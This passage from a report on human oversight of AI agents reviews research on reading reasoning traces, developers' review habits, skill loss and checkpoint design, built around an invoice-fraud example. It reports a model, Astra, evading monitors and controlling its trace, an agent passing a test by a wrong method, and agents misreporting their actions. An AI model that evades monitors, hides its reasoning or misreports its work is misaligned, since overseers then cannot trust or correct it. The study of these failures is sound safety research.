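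OpenAI also tested how well the models followed instructions about the form of the trace, such as writing only in lower-case letters. For traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The ability is harmless in itself, but OpenAI treats it as an early warning because a model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to hide its reasoning.

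OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors, but mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. In other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that require little reasoning. That is only partly reassuring for people who oversee agents, because much of an agent's routine work requires little reasoning. Trace monitorability also fell in tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything.

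Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this gain was real, because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. But OpenAI attributes some of it to monitors misjudging the older model, and some to Astra being worse at concealing a violation in one test. Monitors that saw the whole trajectory generally did worse with Astra.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, in which a model passes information through the same internal layers several times and can do more reasoning before it writes anything. The main fear among some outside experts was that other companies would adopt the design and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its trace.

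Evidence from small looped models is mixed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two such models. The effectiveness of monitoring their reasoning traces stayed fairly stable on five types of task as the loops increased, but fell on logic, science and engineering questions when the models were pressured to conceal or evade. Monitoring only their actions worked much less well throughout. Both models are far smaller than Astra, so the results may not apply to it.

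### What happens when people read traces

Few experiments have measured whether traces help people find errors, and none seems to have tested people reading a trace while an agent acts. The existing studies used short, finished pieces of reasoning that participants could read at their own pace.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) report the most encouraging result. They showed 50 people solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and planted a single error in some of them. Participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning, compared with 60% when the model had been asked simply for an answer. Participants wrongly reported errors in only 7.7% of the correct step-by-step solutions.

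More structure did not always help. When the reasoning began with a plan and then carried it out, people found only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions, but this format was still the most popular overall, with 26% of the votes. Participants also disagreed widely about which step in a solution mattered most, which also suggests that skimming is unreliable. The solutions averaged about four steps, and each percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements, so the study mainly shows that people can check a short trace when asked to look for mistakes.

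People found errors harder to spot in moral judgements, where they had no simple calculation to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one AI judgement about an image and a short scenario, along with the reasoning behind it. 69% reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% when it contained an invented detail, and only 39% when it left out a critical step. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% still reported an error, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses.

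Omissions are the errors most relevant to the payment at step 131. A trace that reads "The invoice matches the order, and the account matches the ledger" would be coherent and true but would omit that the agent had changed the ledger because of an email. To notice this, a reader would have to know what the trace should have included, whereas she could find a contradiction by comparing two of its sentences. In the experiment, a confident tone also made people less likely to notice errors, without changing how much they said they trusted the system.

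Other studies suggest that traces can raise confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. The share was 41.9% for people who saw a reasoning trace and 43.6% for those who saw a summary. It was lowest for those who saw arguments for and against the answer. People accepted more answers when they saw a trace or a summary.

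Reasoning can also draw attention away from what a person already knows. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information about personality that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, and in more than 81% when they saw it. The length of the reasoning made no difference. Similarly, an accountant who remembers that a supplier has used the same bank for 20 years might rely less on that memory after reading an agent's fluent reasoning.

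Together, the experiments suggest that traces help people check reasoning when the errors are visible in the text and the reader has time to look for them. The results give much less reason to expect people to notice a missing fact in a fast-moving trace, particularly while also doing other work.

### Reasoning and actions as evidence

An agent's reasoning trace may show what it is about to do and why, which gives someone a chance to intervene before any harm occurs. The action log records what the agent actually did. If the agent writes in its trace that it checked the new bank details with the supplier, but the log contains no message or call, the accountant should rely on the log.

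OpenAI reports that a monitor could detect many severe kinds of misbehaviour, such as highly destructive actions, from the agent's actions alone. Actions are weaker evidence of intent. If an agent does badly on a test of its abilities, the log of its actions may not show whether it did so deliberately. Its reasoning trace might show this if the model wrote down its reason.

The invoice agent treats the email as genuine, so it has no bad intentions for a trace to reveal. Its trace would probably look reasonable at every step, and a monitor searching for signs of deception might find nothing. But the trace could show what evidence the agent relied on and whether it considered that the email might be forged.

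Timing limits how useful the trace is. The harness may run the ledger change at step 85 as soon as the model requests it, before a person could read the sentence that explains it. She can use the trace to prevent an action only if the run pauses or an automated reviewer reads the trace for her. The change of bank details is easy to reverse, so she could also let it go ahead and check it before approving the payment.

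She does not need to have followed the whole run to step 131. If the prompt let her search the log for the account number, she could find the ledger change and the email before it in seconds, even if the trace misrepresented the agent's reasoning. She could then read the few lines of reasoning around step 84 to see whether the agent had checked the new details, and call the supplier if it had not.

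## How do people supervise agents in practice, and do they keep the skill?

Experiments with planted errors can't show how often people supervise agents well in practice, as an accountant does when she searches the log before approving a payment. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee the agents they use at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All but one of the developers used agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years.

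The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced companies, who probably supervise agents better than most people. The evidence is also limited to what the developers said they did.

### Four forms of oversight

Participants described four forms of oversight work. One was setting limits before the agent acted, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call a priori control. Developers wrote standing instructions for the agent, and some listed things it must never delete. Others kept the default settings, and one used an agent that another team had set up. This is design oversight, and several participants felt it gave them little control over what the agent did.

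The developers also drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and broke the job into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent kept getting the task wrong, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code by hand. The hard part was knowing how much to spell out. Another developer gave the example of a route with a stop on the way, where the agent would build in that one stop when the program needed a setting for how long to stop.

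Participants rarely did real-time monitoring, the study's term for live oversight. Most made no special effort to read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at a log or trace mostly glanced at it. Participants talked far more about post hoc review.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that joint planning made watching the agent seem unnecessary. If the task is small, the agent finishes quickly and the developer can check the result instead. This is the researchers' hypothesis, not a reason participants gave, but it fits how they worked. If it is right, not watching may be much less safe when an agent works alone for an hour.

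Developers who noticed trouble during a run usually relied on indirect signs, such as the run taking unusually long. One had found that an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. There would be no such sign at step 85 of the invoice run, because changing an account number is quick and looks like ordinary work.

Some developers who caught a mistake during a run preferred to restart the agent. One explained that an agent given the right information still "doesn't get back on track", so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and begin again. This is probably because the context still contains the earlier mistake and everything the agent built on it. Restarting is easy when the agent has only edited files that the developer can restore. But before restarting her agent at step 131, the accountant would have to find out which suppliers it had already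 paid, or the new run might pay them twice.

### Shortcuts in post hoc review

Reviewing an agent's code was slow because the developers had not written it. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each correction, developers also had to review all the code again, since the agent might have altered something else. Some developers still read every line of code that other systems would depend on, but they checked prototypes much less.

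To save time, developers used four shortcuts. Each of them could have let the payment at step 131 through.

| Shortcut | What developers did | Why it could miss the changed bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the plan | Treated the agreed plan as a record of what the agent had done | The agent followed the plan, which it wrote before opening the email |
| Trusting the tests | Accepted the work if it passed its tests | A test that compares the payment with the ledger would pass |
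| Skimming | Glanced through the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes | The supplier, the sum and the invoice all look right |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground | Relied on the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge it | Someone new to payments may not know that fraudsters send such emails |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Comparing answers would not help with the invoice, because both agents could read the same forged email and treat it as real.

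Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, because nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time by using it. But the interviews don't show how many errors people missed when using each shortcut. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is probably the most dangerous of the four, because people then rely on it most heavily when they are least able to check its work.

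### What the usage data add

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people in much less detail. It analyses Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

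Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. This is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions has a simpler explanation. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have worked differently from the start.

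Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that some of this supervision had little to do with safety. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If that 32% also held for experienced users, they would have interrupted for that reason in about 3% of turns. None of these figures measures how many harmful actions users failed to stop.

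The interviews and the usage data conflict less than they seem to. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could easily interrupt without having followed the agent's reasoning. The 17% who stepped in because the agent was slow or stuck also resemble the developers who became suspicious when a run took too long. But the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

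The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic gives no overall rate, but the agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and sought approval for an action in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

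Claude made these classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not read the sessions to check them. The same applies to Anthropic's figures for other companies' agents built on Claude, in which a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none.

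Nearly half of those tool calls were for software engineering, which Anthropic describes as unusually easy to supervise. A developer can test code and compare versions before releasing it. In finance, law or medicine, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. So although stepping back seems to work for programmers, the accountant can't assume it is safe for her.

### A right answer reached the wrong way

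A correct result can hide a bad procedure, even in research, where people are used to checking methods. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way scientists would accept.

In one task, an agent had to use recordings of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent passed because its figures fell within the permitted margin. When the researchers checked its method, they found that it had used one fly's speed for the whole group, and that this speed happened to be close to the group average.

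A developer who trusted the test would have accepted this result, and the same procedure could give a badly wrong answer with a different set of flies. The team found the problem because its members knew how to do the analysis and took the time to look. Testing agents was also their job, and this task had a known answer. A biologist with new data has no known answer to check the result against, so the case shows that careful review can find such a problem but isn't evidence of what users usually find.

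Quick checks can help if someone with expertise chooses them. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher looked first at a graph of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph can still look right when every label is off by one frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

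From this work, Passi and Singh identify four components of effective oversight:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails
- observation of what it is doing, including its intermediate steps
- control over how it works, such as limits on its tools and data
- intervention in time to correct a failure

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is little help to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh find that companies building agents still concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. In one example they cite, five agents worked together to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

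The four components overlap heavily with causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues propose, but leave out self-control and fitting intentions. Passi and Singh partly address these by making the employer responsible for giving overseers time, training and the authority to halt a run. They also want software that lets a user click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

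### Whether oversight erodes the overseer's skill

The biologists could recognise a bad method because they had practised the good one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that using agents weakens this kind of ability, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the laboratory report, so the three works are not independent. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

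The argument goes back to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work, yet she still has to take over when it fails. An experienced operator may lose the skill, and a new one may never acquire it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a hypothetical risk. Companies often train models on people's reactions to their output. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing smooth, skimmable summaries, which would make problems harder for later overseers to spot.

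The strongest case of an existing skill declining comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres began routinely using AI to help detect these growths (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after that change.

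Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of these examinations before exposure to AI and in 22.4% afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, treats a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring evidence.

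The Polish result applies only partly to people overseeing agents. The study measured doctors working without AI, whereas an overseer has the agent's work in front of her. The doctors may also have kept their knowledge but become used to the AI pointing things out. That habit would be almost as harmful in oversight as losing the knowledge, because an accountant who waits for the agent to flag suspicious suppliers will miss the ones it doesn't flag.

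The evidence that people fail to acquire a skill is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 Python programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic reports that in this study, done at the company, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest in debugging, or finding out why code fails, a skill people need to check an agent's code. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so the result went against its commercial interest.

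How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who handed it the whole task averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. But Shen and Tamkin identified six such patterns among only 26 people, who chose how to work. More curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more.

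In other experiments, people also generally learned less when AI did the work for them. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The developers who found agents' code hard to review also described feeling distant from it.

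AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their scores when they later worked without it by 0.27 standard deviations, a modest gain, and most of that gain lasted at least a week. People who asked the assistant for explanations gained the most, while those who used it to produce text lost their gains once they had to work alone.

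None of these experiments tested people who supervise agents. They used chat assistants and measured learning over minutes or days. The closest longer-term evidence on overseers comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that over several months reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented on less of it. The study measured the reviewers' behaviour rather than their skill, so they may have kept all of their skill.

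Directing agents may also teach people new things. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't before. About 37% described work previously beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work centred on building for and directing agents. These are self-reports, and developers in the interviews were most inclined to trust the agent when taking on unfamiliar work.

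The experiments therefore support the claim that people who delegate a task while learning it learn less. They do not establish the broader claim that oversight erodes the overseer's skill. An accountant who kept the books herself for 15 years may become rusty, but she knows what a suspicious change of bank details looks like. The company should worry more about her successor, who may only ever have approved payments that an agent prepared.

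### Remedies and how well anyone has tested them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list many possible remedies. The evidence for them comes mostly from other fields, and some are new proposals.

| Remedy | How the accountant's company might use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | She writes down what she expects before she sees what the agent proposes | An experiment with AI advice found that such measures can reduce overreliance |
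| Breaks | She stops after a fixed time at the prompts | Research on vigilance supports rest, but in other kinds of work |
| Rotation | She and a colleague take turns supervising the agent | Indirect, including research on boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles |
| Practice without AI | She processes one day's invoices a month by hand | Plausible from the learning experiments, none of which tested it as a remedy |
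| Planted test cases | The system occasionally shows her a fake payment | Airports use the method to measure how well baggage screeners perform |
| Tracking requests for information | The company checks whether she still asks questions when the sums are large | None yet, as the proposal is new |

Deliberate friction is the best-supported way to change what people decide. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so staff who can choose their own settings may turn the friction off. Friction also takes time. If the accountant had to write down her expectations before each of the afternoon's forty payments, she would probably start copying and pasting them. It would make more sense to ask her only when a supplier's details had changed.

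Planted cases are better established as a way to measure oversight than as a way to improve it. Anthropic used one for measurement in its experiment with 1,053 testers. A company could use missed cases to decide when someone needs a break or retraining, rather than relying on that person's own sense of how alert they are. Nobody appears to have shown that the practice makes people better at overseeing agents. Planted cases are also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to punish people. Staff might then learn to recognise planted cases instead of real fraud.

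Practice without AI is the only remedy in the table that directly addresses the successor's problem, although it takes up some of the time that the agent saves. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and makes the related point that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one has learned from it. Yao's data suggest that tests without AI may help to tell them apart. Before the company puts the successor in charge of the agent, it could ask her to process a week's invoices by hand, with a forged email among them.

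## Which decisions should wait for a person?

The accountant cannot give all 200 steps the same care, however skilled she is, so the company has to choose checkpoints, where the run stops until a person decides how it continues. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) count pauses for both clarification and permission as checkpoints. The invoice agent might stop to ask which of two orders an invoice belongs to, or whether it may send €18,400 to an account it has never paid.

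### Reasons to stop

Waiting for a person is most important when the possible harm is both large and hard to undo. A wrong ledger entry could involve a large sum but is easy to correct. A duplicate payment of €3 may be impossible to recover, but losing it does less harm than interrupting someone. The payment at step 131 is both large and hard to recover.

Uncertainty and novelty are easy to confuse. An agent is uncertain when, for example, an invoice matches two orders equally well. A case is novel when it differs from what the company has handled before, as a first payment to an account does. Novelty is easier to detect at step 85, where the model was not uncertain, because ordinary software can check the account number against every account the company has paid.

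A decision may also need to wait for a person because it affects other people. If the money goes to a fraudster, the real supplier waits to be paid, even though it had no say in whether an agent was used. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the duties that apply to an agent under EU law depend on its field of work, its external actions and the people whose rights those actions affect, rather than on its internal design.

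Some decisions need a person's authority even if the agent would decide well. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance application for property worth $8.2 million. A junior underwriter can approve it in the software, but the insurer's rules require a senior colleague to approve applications of that value. A checkpoint therefore has to send the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

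Singapore's framework for agents has a similar list: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests that banks use customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as criteria. He would require human review for a large transfer to a new recipient, but not for assembling documents within tight permissions.

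On these criteria, the invoice run should stop in only a few places.

| Point in the run | Reasons for or against stopping | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a plan | One decision covers the whole run, and nothing has taken effect | Wait for approval |
| Reading, matching and entering invoices | Frequent, internal and easy to correct | Continue |
| Step 85, changing the supplier's account | Easy to reverse, but new and based on an unverified email | Ask the accountant, hold payments to this supplier and continue with the others |
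| Ordinary payments to accounts the company has paid before | Modest sums and familiar recipients | Continue, up to a daily limit |
| Step 131, paying €18,400 to the new account | Large, hard to reverse and harmful to the real supplier if wrong | Wait until she has confirmed the account |
| Four o'clock, an hour before the bank sends the day's payments | The total may leave too little for wages | Wait for one review of the batch |

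Asking at step 85 gives her time to call the supplier while the agent keeps working. If she has confirmed the account by step 131, the agent doesn't need to stop again before paying. A limit based only on the amount would also stop this payment, but it would stop every other large bill too and miss a fraudster who asked for €4,900.

### Weighing the risk against the interruption

These criteria do not settle how much risk justifies an interruption. A simple rule is to stop when the loss that the stop should prevent, on average, exceeds its cost:

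p × L × q > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, q is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c is the cost of stopping. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, the loss would be $10,000, and each stop costs $1 of the reviewer's time. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 10% of harmful actions. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session, at which rate each stop would prevent an average loss of $1.70. After 50 or more prompts they caught 5%, which would reduce that to $0.50.

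Under the rule, a telephone call is clearly worthwhile at step 131. Suppose 2% of emailed changes of bank details are fraudulent, and a call costing €10 of the accountant's time exposes 90% of the frauds. The call would prevent an average loss of 0.02 × €18,400 × 0.9, or about €331. If a €300 payment to a long-standing account had a one-in-10,000 chance of being fraudulent, the same call would prevent an average loss of about three cents.

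All these figures except the two catch rates are invented, and the rule leaves out several things that could change its result, such as the cost of refusing good actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused about 8% of legitimate requests even with the shortest prompt. If each wrong refusal cost $20 in delay, these refusals would add about $1.60 to the average cost of a stop, and stopping would no longer be worthwhile in the first example.

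The rule also treats a hundred losses of $1,000 as equal to one loss of $100,000, although only the second might bankrupt the company. It puts a monetary value on harm to people who never agreed to the risk, and it ignores any legal or professional duty to have a person decide. An organisation may therefore need to keep some checkpoints that the rule would remove.

Nobody knows p exactly, either. If an average of one payment in 1,000 were harmful, an agent would still have a 37% chance of making 1,000 payments without a harmful one. A clean record is therefore better evidence about common mistakes than about rare ones, which weakens the case for the common proposal to relax approvals as an agent proves reliable. Fraudsters can also change p by learning which payments are never held for approval and imitating them.

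Pausing for a person's decision can be expensive. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service AI agent. The figure is second-hand and covers only one type of work, but it shows why a company would want to know what each checkpoint achieves.

### How one stop can weaken the others

The rule applies to each stop separately, but the same person may have to review all of them. Suppose a reviewer checks five risky actions a day, each with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. If she catches 17% of the harmful ones, her checks cost $5 a day and prevent an average of $85 in daily losses.

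The company then adds 50 checks on routine actions, which have an average expected loss of $1 each. If the risky actions come last and her catch rate for them has fallen to 5%, those five checks prevent $25 in losses. Even if her catch rate stays at 17% throughout the routine checks, they prevent only another $8.50. The company has spent $50 more on oversight and prevents less than half as much loss as before.

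An extra checkpoint should therefore have to cover the damage it does to the others:

p × L × q > c + D

D is the loss that the other checkpoints stop preventing when one more is added. In this example, 50 extra prompts reduce the value of the risky checks by $60, so each extra prompt costs an average of $1.20 in lost protection, more than the dollar of time it takes. D is hard to estimate but could be the larger cost, and a company that counts only time will miss it.

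The independent researcher Emre Turan simulates the same problem in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan assembled 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. A program scores each action's risk and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%.

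At every review capacity tested, sending every action to the reviewer did worse than sending only the most effective share. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions, the most effective share, let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the most effective share rose to 72%.

The simulation's result follows from its assumed fatigue curve. It optimistically assumes that reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. The simulation mainly shows that if attention declines in roughly this way, the safest number of checkpoints is below the maximum.

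An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time once there were 50 harmless ones. A policy that sent only 26% stopped it every time until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with enough of them it let the malicious action through just as often.

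### Whether people agree about what is risky

Turan also measured how much reviewers agree about which actions are risky. Three reviewers labelled the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45.

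But all three reviewers were language models playing a role. The score measures how differently a model behaves when told to be cautious or pragmatic, which is weak evidence about human disagreement. Human reviewers could plausibly disagree too, because a command that deletes unsaved work may be acceptable to one developer and alarming to another.

Some evidence on a narrower question comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, in which Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 participants which personal data they would let an assistant share in various situations. Each person's choices were consistent within similar situations and often resembled other people's. A model trained on the choices predicted them with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when only its high-confidence predictions were counted.

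Software that can predict a user's preferences could answer many prompts on their behalf. However, participants often granted too much access or too little, and a model that imitates them may repeat those mistakes. Preferences about sharing data also differ from judgements about whether a payment is fraudulent, which can be right or wrong. For payments, the company would do better to set one policy than to have the software copy each accountant's habits.

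### Kinds of checkpoint

A checkpoint need not be a prompt about one action. The main alternatives differ in what they ask the person to decide.

| Checkpoint | What the person decides | Where it works best | How it could fail on the invoice run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Whether the approach is right | Before any action, when changes are cheap | The agent writes the plan before it reads the forged email |
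| Approval of a single action | Whether this action may go ahead | Rare actions with serious effects | The prompt shows a familiar supplier and omits the changed account |
| Batch review | Whether a group of waiting actions may go ahead | Actions that can wait, and harms that appear only in the total | She approves forty payments at a glance |
| Random sampling | Whether a randomly chosen piece of work is sound | Measuring common mistakes | The sample probably misses a single fraud |
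| A question from the agent | How to settle something the agent does not know | Ambiguous instructions and missing facts | The agent has no doubts about the email |

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) requires each step of a plan to contain a single action, so that the plan is easier to check. "Enter the invoice and pay it" would have to be split into two steps, because the accountant might want to approve only the first.

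In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 13 people at an industrial research laboratory repair faulty plans for a team of agents. Ten preferred to inspect the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. Advanced editing tools, such as one for merging steps, reduced effort but did not produce better plans. As the sessions went on, participants tired, trusted the tools more and began to accept plausible results without checking them, even though they were relatively critical users. The group was small, and all its members used language models daily.

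A revised plan needs another review because a small correction can accidentally break the connection between steps. In a separate test on arithmetic tasks, He and colleagues found that plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when a model rewrote the whole plan in response to feedback, but 54.5% of the time when it rewrote only a selected part without seeing the rest.

Checks during the run can catch mistakes that develop later. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, designed a way to schedule these checks. They watched eight people supervise agents and found that people commonly confirmed the result, searched for the first error, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the later steps. An extra check takes time, but it leaves fewer steps to search and redo. Their program works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected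 time.

In one five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85 to 90% chance on each of the others. Once the first step has passed, the program schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. It skips the check after step 4 because the agent is reliable enough on steps 4 and 5 for one check to cover both.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks.

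This is good evidence that checking only at the end wastes time when agents often make mistakes. It does not show that the schedule prevents harm, because the program minimises time and assumes that a person who checks a step always knows whether it is right, in effect setting q to 100%. The program also treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing the step, so it might place a check just after a payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

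Their participants were also poor judges of where checks belonged. They wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping basket, but agents often failed at those. A company should therefore base its checkpoints on recorded errors as well as staff opinion. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) offers measures that could help, including how often and how far into the run users take over, and whether they hand control back. If the accountant usually takes over near the end, the earlier checks may be in the wrong places.

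Many people still watch more closely than a schedule would require. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. This may suit short programming tasks, but forty payments are easier to review together. A single list would let the accountant compare the total with the money needed for wages, which she cannot do from separate prompts. The software could put new accounts and unusual sums at the top to make the list harder to approve at a glance.

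Random sampling is a poor way to stop a single fraud. A reviewer who checked two of a day's forty payments at random would have a 5% chance of choosing the one fraudulent payment. Sampling is much better at measuring common errors. If an agent put 10% of invoices in the wrong category, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one miscategorized invoice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests comparing agents' summaries with the raw action logs, which a company could do for each run in the sample.

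Questions from the agent can bring in facts that nobody thought to provide. But in the nine systems that Zhou and colleagues tried, agents that paused usually did so because they could not continue, for instance without a password, rather than to check their work so far. Developers can make agents ask at other times. For example, a permission rule for changed bank details could trigger a question to the accountant. Asking only "Shall I proceed?" would give her almost no information. A useful question would tell her that the request for a new account came by email, that nobody has verified it and that the old telephone number is on file.

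### What makes a stop effective

Stopping the run achieves little unless the reviewer has evidence that could show the action is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's outputs but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was similar across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. At step 131, the accountant could spend ten minutes comparing the invoice with the order and feel more confident, but only the supplier can confirm that the account is real.

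The evidence should also come from a source other than the agent's description of its work. The most common error in the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it had done. In one case, an agent's log recorded that it had chosen 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July. A payment prompt should therefore take the account number from the payment itself. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues add in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people's idea of a correct result can change as they check it, so it helps to write down beforehand what would count as confirmation.

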